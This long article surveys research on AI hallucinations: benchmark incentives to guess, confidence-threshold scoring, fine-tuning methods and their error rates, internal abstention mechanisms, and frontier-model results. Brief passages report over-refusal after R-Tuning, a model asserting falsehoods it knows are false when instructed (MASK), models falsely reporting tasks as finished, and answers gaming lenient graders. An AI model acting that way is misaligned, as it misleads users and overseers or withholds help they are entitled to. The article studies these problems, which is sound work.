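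Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks that were on popular leaderboards, or had their own, in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam; SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes a set of tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI grader scores replies to real requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

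Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but a model that gets every question wrong can still score perfectly on that measure by stating 0% confidence each time.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same incentive to guess in four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. On a question with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing. Mistakes in the answer key strengthen that incentive. An audit it cites found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions, and on those a model can gain a point by repeating the key's mistake but not by declining to answer.

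All this shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it has shaped the models people use. In their website summary, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on accuracy, which is evidence that developers can resist the incentive. Some developers have also begun to report scores that penalise errors. For example, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

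### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t).

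If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a one-point penalty for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%, and a nine-point penalty to 90%. The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point, so it favours answering whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving no points for a wrong answer and partial credit equal to the threshold for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

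Suppose a well-calibrated model is asked 100 questions. It is 95% confident of its answer to 50 of them, 60% confident on 30 and 30% confident on the other 20. If it answers them all, the expected number of errors is 2.5 in the first group, 12 in the second and 14 in the third, or 28.5 in total. The table compares this with two more cautious policies.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
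|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 71.5 | 28.5 | 0 | **71.5** | 43 | −14 |
| Answer above 50% | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 | 65.5 | **51** | 22 |
| Answer above 75% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 47.5 | 45 | **40** |

Each policy scores best under the penalty that matches it. The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows, so a developer who sets the penalty also sets how cautious the highest-scoring model will be.

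A chatbot that declines more often also withholds more correct answers. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% prevents 12 errors but withholds 18 answers that would have been right. Someone who wants a film's release date would probably accept the extra errors to get those answers, but someone asking about the dose of a medicine might not.

Even the strictest policy in the table leaves 2.5 expected errors among the 50 answers to which the model assigns 95% confidence. The model cannot identify which of those answers are wrong, so a threshold above 95% would prevent the errors only by making it decline all 100 questions. Abstention can eliminate errors while still answering questions only where certainty is possible, as when a database looks up a correct entry. Certainty is rarely possible for a chatbot that answers from what it has learned, so in practice the threshold sets an error rate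 above zero.

The example also assumes good calibration. If the model were right on only 80% of the questions it was 95% sure of, the strictest policy would leave 10 errors instead of 2.5. The threshold would also let through falsehoods that the model is as confident in as facts, whether it copied them from its training text or has too little memory to distinguish them from facts.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

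Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The SAT, a US college entrance test, used to deduct marks for them, and several Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues propose building on this idea by telling the model the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They also propose adding such rules to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

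A hidden penalty for wrong answers favours whichever model happens to be suitably cautious. A model suited to a one-point penalty will lose to a more cautious one when the penalty is nine points. If benchmark designers state the penalty in the question, a single model can in principle do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The designers then don't have to agree on how harmful a wrong answer is, and could even choose the penalties at random.

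In their February 2026 test of four models on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues examined whether open rubrics would reward a consistency check, a simple method of reducing errors. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know".

The table gives each result without the check and then with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, and the last column is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

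| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Error rate, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, one-point penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

When the questions included nothing about scoring, the check prevented about two-thirds of the errors of three models and a third of Claude's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, including accuracy.

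The improvement in accuracy needs some qualification, because the check worked differently when errors carried no penalty. Abstaining makes no sense in that condition, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. The penalty alone also accounts for much of the incentive to use the check. When the researchers applied a one-point penalty that the questions had not mentioned, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28.

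Stating the rule helped the models choose when to answer. Without the consistency check, the stated rule raised GPT-5's score under the one-point penalty from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The experiment supports open rubrics as a way to test and steer models, but it does not show whether developers would build more cautious chatbots if the leaderboards changed.

### How well models follow a stated threshold

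The models scored much worse when wrong answers carried larger penalties. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. A negative score with a nine-point penalty means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. In all but one case the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough.

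*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve such decisions through instructions alone. Its prompt asks the model to state its confidence in its answer as a number, gives the payoff for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 70%.

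They tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. They report the share of given answers that were false, which converts to the following rates over all questions for GPT-5 mini:

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |

After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to find out what it had withheld. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. This trade-off is good for many purposes, but 36% of the answers the model gave were still wrong. A calibrated model that followed the 70% threshold would have been wrong on fewer than 30% of its answers.

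More extreme payoffs suggest that the model was not calculating a confidence threshold. In a related test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. A model should then answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the share of false answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points reduced that share to 28%. A correct answer earns only one point, so the model should always abstain at that reward, yet GPT-5 mini still gave two-thirds of the answers it had right.

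Penalizing wrong answers and rewarding abstention are mathematically equivalent, so these results suggest that wording affects a model's behavior in ways the theory leaves out. Kalai and colleagues compared the two wordings in a small test of their own and found similar performance, but they did not use such extreme values.

A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain is less reliable still. With it, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the PopQA questions, and Meta's small Llama 3 model 0.2%. Alternatively, the model can state its confidence in every answer, and software can show the user only the answers with the highest confidence. For GPT-5 mini, this worked slightly better than I-CALM. With the same number of answers displayed, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% for I-CALM. I-CALM did better on the other two models in the comparison.

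### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and PopQA has a correct answer that someone could look up. Users also ask questions that nobody can answer as worded, because the information doesn't exist or the question leaves out something essential. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should.

According to Ravikumar, the benchmark showed that fine-tuning models for step-by-step reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in fields the training covered. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction fits the incentive argument, because such training usually rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for declining. Ravikumar also cites experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which training on school mathematics problems made models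 more likely to call unavailable software tools. The problems involved no tools, but the training rewarded the model for always producing an answer.

A theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) links declining to answer to the mathematical results on inevitable errors. A system that answers every question and treats different wordings of the same question consistently must give infinitely many wrong answers on some classes of problem, including some in basic arithmetic, unless it can in effect compute when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar distinguishes this ability from abstaining below a confidence threshold, because a chatbot that does the latter might still be confident and wrong.

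Ravikumar's proposed reforms go a little further than open rubrics. Benchmarks would count abstention as a third outcome, publish how often each model abstains, report calibration next to accuracy, and break down results by model capability. Publishing the abstention rate would show which models avoid errors mainly by answering very little. Ravikumar considers these changes necessary but not sufficient, because they affect which models look best but do not by themselves enable a model to recognise what it doesn't know.

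### What declining costs

Critics accept that a chatbot can avoid errors by declining to answer, but doubt that people would want to use one that does. Wei Xing argues in the Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Xing cites an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people paid less attention to displays that flagged uncertain readings than to displays that seemed confident, even when the confident readings were wrong.

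The concern is reasonable, but the 30% figure has little support. Xing derives it from the preprint's analysis of rare facts, which uses 20% as a hypothetical share for birthdays. People also ask chatbots to draft letters or explain familiar ideas, and these tasks rarely depend on a fact that appeared once in the training text. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate on SimpleQA is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because that benchmark consists of obscure questions. Commercial pressure to answer could explain the fall in refusals that NewsGuard recorded, but so could web search.

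A chatbot can also be cautious without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out doubtful details, asking for clarification and giving a less precise answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. These replies still help the user. The scoring rules in their experiment cover only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so they do not reward such replies.

Xing's second objection is cost. A system that generates several answers and compares them needs more computation than one that gives its first answer, and the difference is large for a service with millions of queries a day. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment uses a model three times per question, twice to answer and once to compare the answers. The experiment cost $2,779, or roughly three cents per question for each model and scoring rule. That would be trivial for a legal or medical query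 but expensive for a free chatbot.

Some methods need less computation, however. I-CALM gets an answer and a confidence estimate in a single response. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model needs much less computation to identify its limits than to be accurate. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to assess whether its Māori is good enough to answer.

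Xing agrees that the extra cost is justified in medical diagnosis, financial trading and supply chains, where errors have serious consequences. The threshold formula implies something similar, since a higher penalty for errors justifies more caution. The remaining disagreement is mostly about everyday chatbots, where a single error usually does little harm and the same service answers questions about both film trivia and medicines.

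### Answers that are partly true

Thresholds are much harder to apply to long answers. An answer with 20 independent statements, each 98% likely to be true, has only about a 67% chance of being free of errors. A model with a 75% threshold for the whole answer would therefore decline to give it, although nearly everything in it is right. If the model applied the threshold to each statement instead, it would give the whole answer, including any errors. It is more sensible to judge each statement and drop the doubtful ones, but a benchmark can reward this only if its grader identifies which statements are false.

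Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rubrics Fail* that graders often miss false statements in medicine. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose. An AI grader then marked both versions against the same rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. (This kind of rubric doesn't tell the answering model how errors are scored.) The two versions often received the same score.

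Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Checklists worked best when they named specific facts to check and were weakest on mistakes their writers had not anticipated. A penalty cannot discourage an error that the grader doesn't detect, and a model may gain points by adding unsupported details that make an answer look complete.

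Web search doesn't remove the need for thresholds either. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that when a search finds nothing conclusive, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

### Who decides how cautious a chatbot should be

Users rarely say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this gives ordinary benchmarks an advantage, since they resemble real conversations more closely than questions with a scoring rule attached. A model that abstains correctly when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when a user asks a question without mentioning a penalty.

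The preprint's proposal lets a deployer fill this gap by putting the threshold in the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. A pharmacy could require 95% confidence for questions about doses, and a quiz app could tell the model to guess. In experiments so far, models have followed such instructions only loosely, so the pharmacy would need to measure how often the resulting answers were wrong.

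If neither the user nor the deployer sets a threshold, the developer's general standards apply. OpenAI publishes its standards in the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. Kalai and colleagues write on OpenAI's website that, under the Spec, it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Express uncertainty" and a separate rule to avoid factual errors among the guidelines in the 2025 version.

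The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models makes calibration part of honesty. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. This is more than a preference for caution, because needless hedging also counts as a fault.

Neither standard specifies how sure a chatbot must be before it answers. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's version a vague ranking that puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty for wrong answers, however small, satisfies that ranking, so it allows both a chatbot that answers when it is 20% sure and one that waits until it is 90% sure. Anthropic's standard would require the first chatbot to make clear that it was guessing, but it also leaves open when a chatbot should decline to answer.

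## How far fine-tuning reduces errors

Developers put standards like these into practice mainly by fine-tuning, which can change when a model answers as well as what it says. In experiments on small models, the best method cut the error rate by more than half with little loss of accuracy. Other methods raised the error rate. One made a model decline to answer more than 90% of a set of school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83% of them before fine-tuning.

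### Teaching answers the model doesn't know

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on questions with reference answers to make those answers more probable. This teaches the model to use the desired form for answers it has already learned. But when a reference answer is new to the model, the training pushes it to state something it has no basis for, and it may learn to do the same with other questions.

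In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures of facts it could already recall and facts that were new to it. They found that learning the new facts made the model more likely to hallucinate.

Later experiments are consistent with this. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from the CRAG benchmark. They then tested the models on CRAG and on three question sets not used in training. (Their "hallucination rate" is the error rate as defined here.) Without retrieval, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's average error rate from 53% to 75%. About two-thirds of the increase came from questions Llama had previously declined, because after training it never abstained. The rest came from a fall in accuracy, from 32% to 25%.

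Training did less harm with retrieval. Llama's accuracy rose from 38% to 41%, but its error rate also rose, from 54% to 59%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training does more harm without retrieval because more of the reference answers are then outside the model's knowledge. This gives developers a reason to add facts to a chatbot by supplying documents rather than through training.

### Preferences and refusals

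Fine-tuning can also use comparisons between answers instead of examples to copy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained models on preferences for the more factual of two answers. The criterion for choosing the preferred answer is essential. Most chatbots go through some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly, and people can rate a false answer highly if it is fluent and they don't check it.

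Wei and colleagues included RLHF among their comparison methods. Without retrieval, its benefits did not carry over to new question sets. On CRAG, it lowered Llama's error rate from 45% to 35%, with a small loss of accuracy. But on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the error rate rose from 49% to 61% and accuracy fell from 44% to 23%. With retrieval, RLHF helped on all four question sets. On Natural Questions, for example, it lowered the error rate from 51% to 44% and raised accuracy from 45% to 52%.

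A more direct approach is to teach the model to refuse questions outside its knowledge. In R-Tuning, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, some of the reference answers are "I don't know". Wei and colleagues had the model answer each training question 256 times and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong. They then applied supervised fine-tuning as usual.

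R-Tuning reduced errors but caused over-refusal, where a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Without retrieval, Qwen's error rate fell from 61% to 11%, but its accuracy also fell, from 23% to 10%. Accuracy fell much further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The original model answered 83% correctly and 16% wrongly. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, it abstained from 91% of the problems and solved only 2%. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar kinds of question, whether or not it could answer them.

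### Rewarding abstention over a wrong answer

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need a reference answer to copy. If the grader only marks answers right or wrong, the model learns to guess, for the same reason that accuracy benchmarks favour guessing.

TruthRL uses three reward values instead, +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers each training question several times, and training compares each reward with the average for that question. If the model is right once, abstains once and is wrong twice, the average is −0.25. The abstention scores above average, so training makes it more likely. If the model is right three times and abstains once, the average is 0.75, so training makes the abstention less likely. In general,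 training favours abstention on a question when the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

The table gives Llama's average results on the four question sets under each method. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions | Accuracy with retrieval | Error rate with retrieval |
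|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Supervised, reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement, right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | **52.2%** | 47.7% |
| Reinforcement, three values | 31.0% | **20.5%** | 48.5% | 44.4% | **18.8%** |

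The two forms of reinforcement learning differ only in how they treat abstention. Rewarding right answers alone gives the highest accuracy in both settings. The three-valued reward lowers accuracy by six to eight percentage points but cuts the error rate by more than half.

The table also shows that retrieval did not reduce the untrained Llama's errors. It helped with some questions but also made the model abstain less, much as refusals fell when commercial chatbots added web search. For the model trained with three values, retrieval mostly turned abstentions into correct answers.

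The gains came from more correct answers as well as more abstentions. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with three values abstained from 84.5% and was wrong on the rest, while the models trained only to be right were wrong nearly every time. On questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, its error rate fell from 40% to 17%. Abstentions on these questions rose by four percentage points, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

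This method transferred to new subjects much better than R-Tuning did. On the GSM8K problems, the model's error rate fell from 16% to 13%, its accuracy rose slightly to 85%, and it abstained from fewer than 3%. It did less well on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Without retrieval, its error rate there fell from 65% to 16%, but it answered only 8% of the questions correctly, so it would have earned a higher reward by declining them all.

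### Choosing the threshold during training

The developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining, as the I-CALM prompt did through instructions. When an abstention earns a points, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a, with these results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions |
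|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% prevented 7.5 errors per 100 questions and lost about one correct answer. Raising it again to 75% prevented another 3.6 errors but lost another 6.1 correct answers. About 63% of the answers withheld in that step were correct, as expected if the model's confidence in them was between 50% and 75%.

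Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining strikes the best balance, but their main score also gives abstentions zero, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the model trained with +0.5 would score about 52 and the one trained with zero about 49. Even the most cautious of the three models was wrong in 24% of the answers it gave.

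They also tried to help the model by giving it a full point for answering "I don't know" to the questions it had failed 256 times. The average error rate hardly changed, and the balance of right over wrong answers got slightly worse. They explain that the list of unknown questions was made before training, but the model's abilities change during training. R-Tuning relies on the same kind of fixed list.

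These results come from testing models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading chatbots, on short, easy-to-grade questions. Wei and colleagues repeated the CRAG evaluation with three AI graders, and the error rate stayed between 18% and 20%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold fixed in training may not suit every use, since the same model may serve both a quiz app and a pharmacy. Developers can instead train the model to state its confidence with each answer and let the deployer decide which answers to show. Damani and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They score the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

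One reward of this kind is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The first term rewards being right. The second, known as the Brier score, deducts the square of the gap between the confidence and the outcome.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. The table gives its reward for different confidence statements.

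| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average in the third row, for instance, is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. For any probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

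The model maximizes its reward by stating q = p, which makes the second term zero. The reward is then p², so it is highest when the model also chooses the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score alone would not provide that second reason. A model could give an answer sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Adding a reward for correctness fixes this for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. Under a logarithmic rule with that reward, a correct answer stated with confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A model that gives its best answer, has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence would average about −0.31. It would score higher by giving an answer sure to be wrong with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

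Training a model to report its confidence honestly reduces errors only if someone acts on that confidence. A false date given with 30% confidence is still a factual error, though it is less misleading than one stated flatly. A deployer can, for example, withhold answers with confidence below 75%, and can change that threshold without retraining the model. But the training reward favors honest reporting only on the kinds of question used in training, and confidence that is accurate for history questions may be too high for questions about drug doses.

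### Rewards from checking documents

Most chatbot answers are longer than a date or a name, so a grader can't just compare them with an answer key. It can instead retrieve documents on the subject and check whether they contradict the answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), proposes a pass-or-fail reward based on this kind of check.

A pass-or-fail reward encourages a model to leave out doubtful details. For example, an answer might contain 18 statements that are each 99% likely to be true and two that are each 70% likely, all independent. The answer would then have about a 41% chance of containing no error. Dropping the two doubtful statements would raise this to 83%.

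The same reward also favours saying very little. Cutting the answer to a single statement would raise the chance of passing to 99%, so the developer must also reward useful content or penalise the model for departing too far from its original behaviour.

The developer must also decide how to treat statements that no document mentions. If the grader penalises only contradictions, an invented birthday for an obscure chemist may pass because nobody has published the real one. If it penalises everything it can't confirm, the model may learn to leave out true but poorly documented facts. Wei and colleagues point out that retrieved documents can themselves contain errors. A model trained on rewards based on an out-of-date election page would learn to prefer the wrong deadline.

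### Training on a single question

Models sometimes answer a question even after recognizing that it has no answer, so they don't need training to recognize the problem. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the total cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The call costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the rate for the first 16 minutes. Models trained to reason step by step often note in their working that the rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, still invented an answer more than 40% of the time when it had explicitly identified missing information of this kind.

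Li and Gu trained this habit away using only the payphone question. They used two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher stayed fixed and received an extra instruction to answer if the question gave enough information and abstain if it did not. The student saw only the question and wrote 32 responses. For each piece of text in those responses, the training compared the two copies' probabilities and made the student less likely to produce pieces to which the teacher gave a low probability. They repeated this process ten times. Nobody had to supply a correct answer or label the question as unanswerable.

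The test had 744 questions on mathematics, history and science, and slightly more than half were unanswerable as written. The students took it without the instruction.

| Model and method | Answerable, answered correctly | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 90.6% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on 1,120 questions | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
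| Qwen3-4B, trained on one question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92.1% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on one question | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

The improvement carried over to subjects unrelated to payphones. On graduate-level science questions with missing information, the share that Qwen3-4B declined nearly tripled, to 72.5%. Li and Gu think training on one question worked better than training on a thousand partly because about two-fifths of the larger set was answerable. The student and teacher models already agreed on those answerable questions, so the questions contributed little to the training.

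After training, Qwen3-4B gained 39 percentage points on unanswerable questions but lost 3.5 on answerable ones, so whether training helps overall depends on what users ask. If fewer than about 8% of their questions lacked essential information, the trained model would handle fewer questions correctly overall than the original. The break-even point rises to about 22% if the alternative is giving the original model the instruction. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse after training on one question than with the instruction.

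The benefit also depends on the training question. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the complete payphone question, the benefit disappeared. They also ranked 599 unanswerable questions by how much the student and teacher initially disagreed, and trained a separate model on each of six. The two questions from the top of the list worked well, while the two from the bottom gave almost no benefit. But the payphone question ranked 541st and still gave a better result than any of the six, so the ranking is an imperfect predictor of how well a question will work.

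### Why a model answers when it should abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this habit. They studied the inner workings of ten small models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

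A model chooses each piece of text by scoring every possible piece. Nguyen and colleagues took these scores just before the response began and subtracted the highest score among pieces that would open an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest among all the others. The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions, which means that the models had some internal information about answerability. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

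The score difference is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the components responsible for it. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them. Gates on components that mattered to the decision resisted, while the others gave way. In the typical model, about 5% of the components mattered.

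Of these components, those in earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, while those that favoured abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse it. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the later components a thousandfold, the models still answered almost as many unanswerable questions as before. A small separate classifier that used the activity of the same components to determine whether to answer was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own decisions, with 2.5 times fewer false abstentions.

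Li and Gu's results fit this account, since training changed how their models used information they already had. After training on the payphone question, the models' internal activity indicated a missing premise about as clearly as before, but the models overrode their own diagnosis just over a tenth as often.

Both studies concern questions whose defects a reader could detect from the question or the passage. When a model misremembers a birthday, there may be no such sign of the error. If Guo and Li's limited-memory theorem applies, a model assigns some falsehoods the same confidence as facts, so making it more or less willing to answer will not separate them. The TruthRL experiments suggest that models do have some internal signal that they don't know many of the facts they lack, since training taught them to decline most of the hardest questions. The remaining errors include those for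 which this signal was missing or too weak.

### Errors in frontier models

The leading commercial models make far fewer errors than they did a year ago, but Claude's improvement comes mostly from broader knowledge. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on AA-Omniscience to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions to higher accuracy. By June 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on that benchmark but 15th for avoiding false answers when it did not have the right one.

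The error rate on the benchmark fell from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 12% for Fable 5.2, even though the current questions are harder, because the newer model more often had the knowledge needed to answer. When it lacked that knowledge, it was no more likely to abstain than the older model.

Other recent Claude models follow this pattern. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, higher than its predecessor's, because it answers more often when uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a net score of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, meaning that correct answers exceeded wrong ones by 57 percentage points. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

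Since the net score barely moved, the newer model must have added about as many wrong answers as correct ones. The older model is therefore better wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is evidence that a capable model can be much more cautious. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, its error rate is at most about 2.3%, roughly a fifth of Fable 5.2's. Small models trained with a three-valued reward also became more cautious, but we can't tell from a benchmark score which training method produced it, or whether fine-tuning was responsible at all.

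Progress also varies with the kind of error. In about 4,100 automated test investigations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 invented the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages significantly less often than previous models. It also less often reported tasks as finished when they were not.

Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on another test, MASK, which measures whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or from the deployer's instructions. When instructed to, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but treated the request as low in harm. A confidence threshold can't prevent these errors, because the model isn't uncertain about the facts.

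## Whether errors can be detected and corrected before the user sees them

Even the best fine-tuned models make errors. To keep these from reaching users, a deployer can check each answer with a detector, which flags statements likely to be false, or use retrieval to give the model relevant documents before it answers. Both methods can prevent many errors, but each misses some, and detectors also flag true statements. In a 2026 study of questions about heart disease, fewer than half of the claims a detector flagged were hallucinations, and some corrections turned true claims into false ones.

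### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Their method, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning:

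1. The system asks the model the same question several times (ten in their main experiments), with a setting that lets the answers vary.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. The system calculates the entropy, H, from each group's share of the answers, p:

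H = −Σ p ln p

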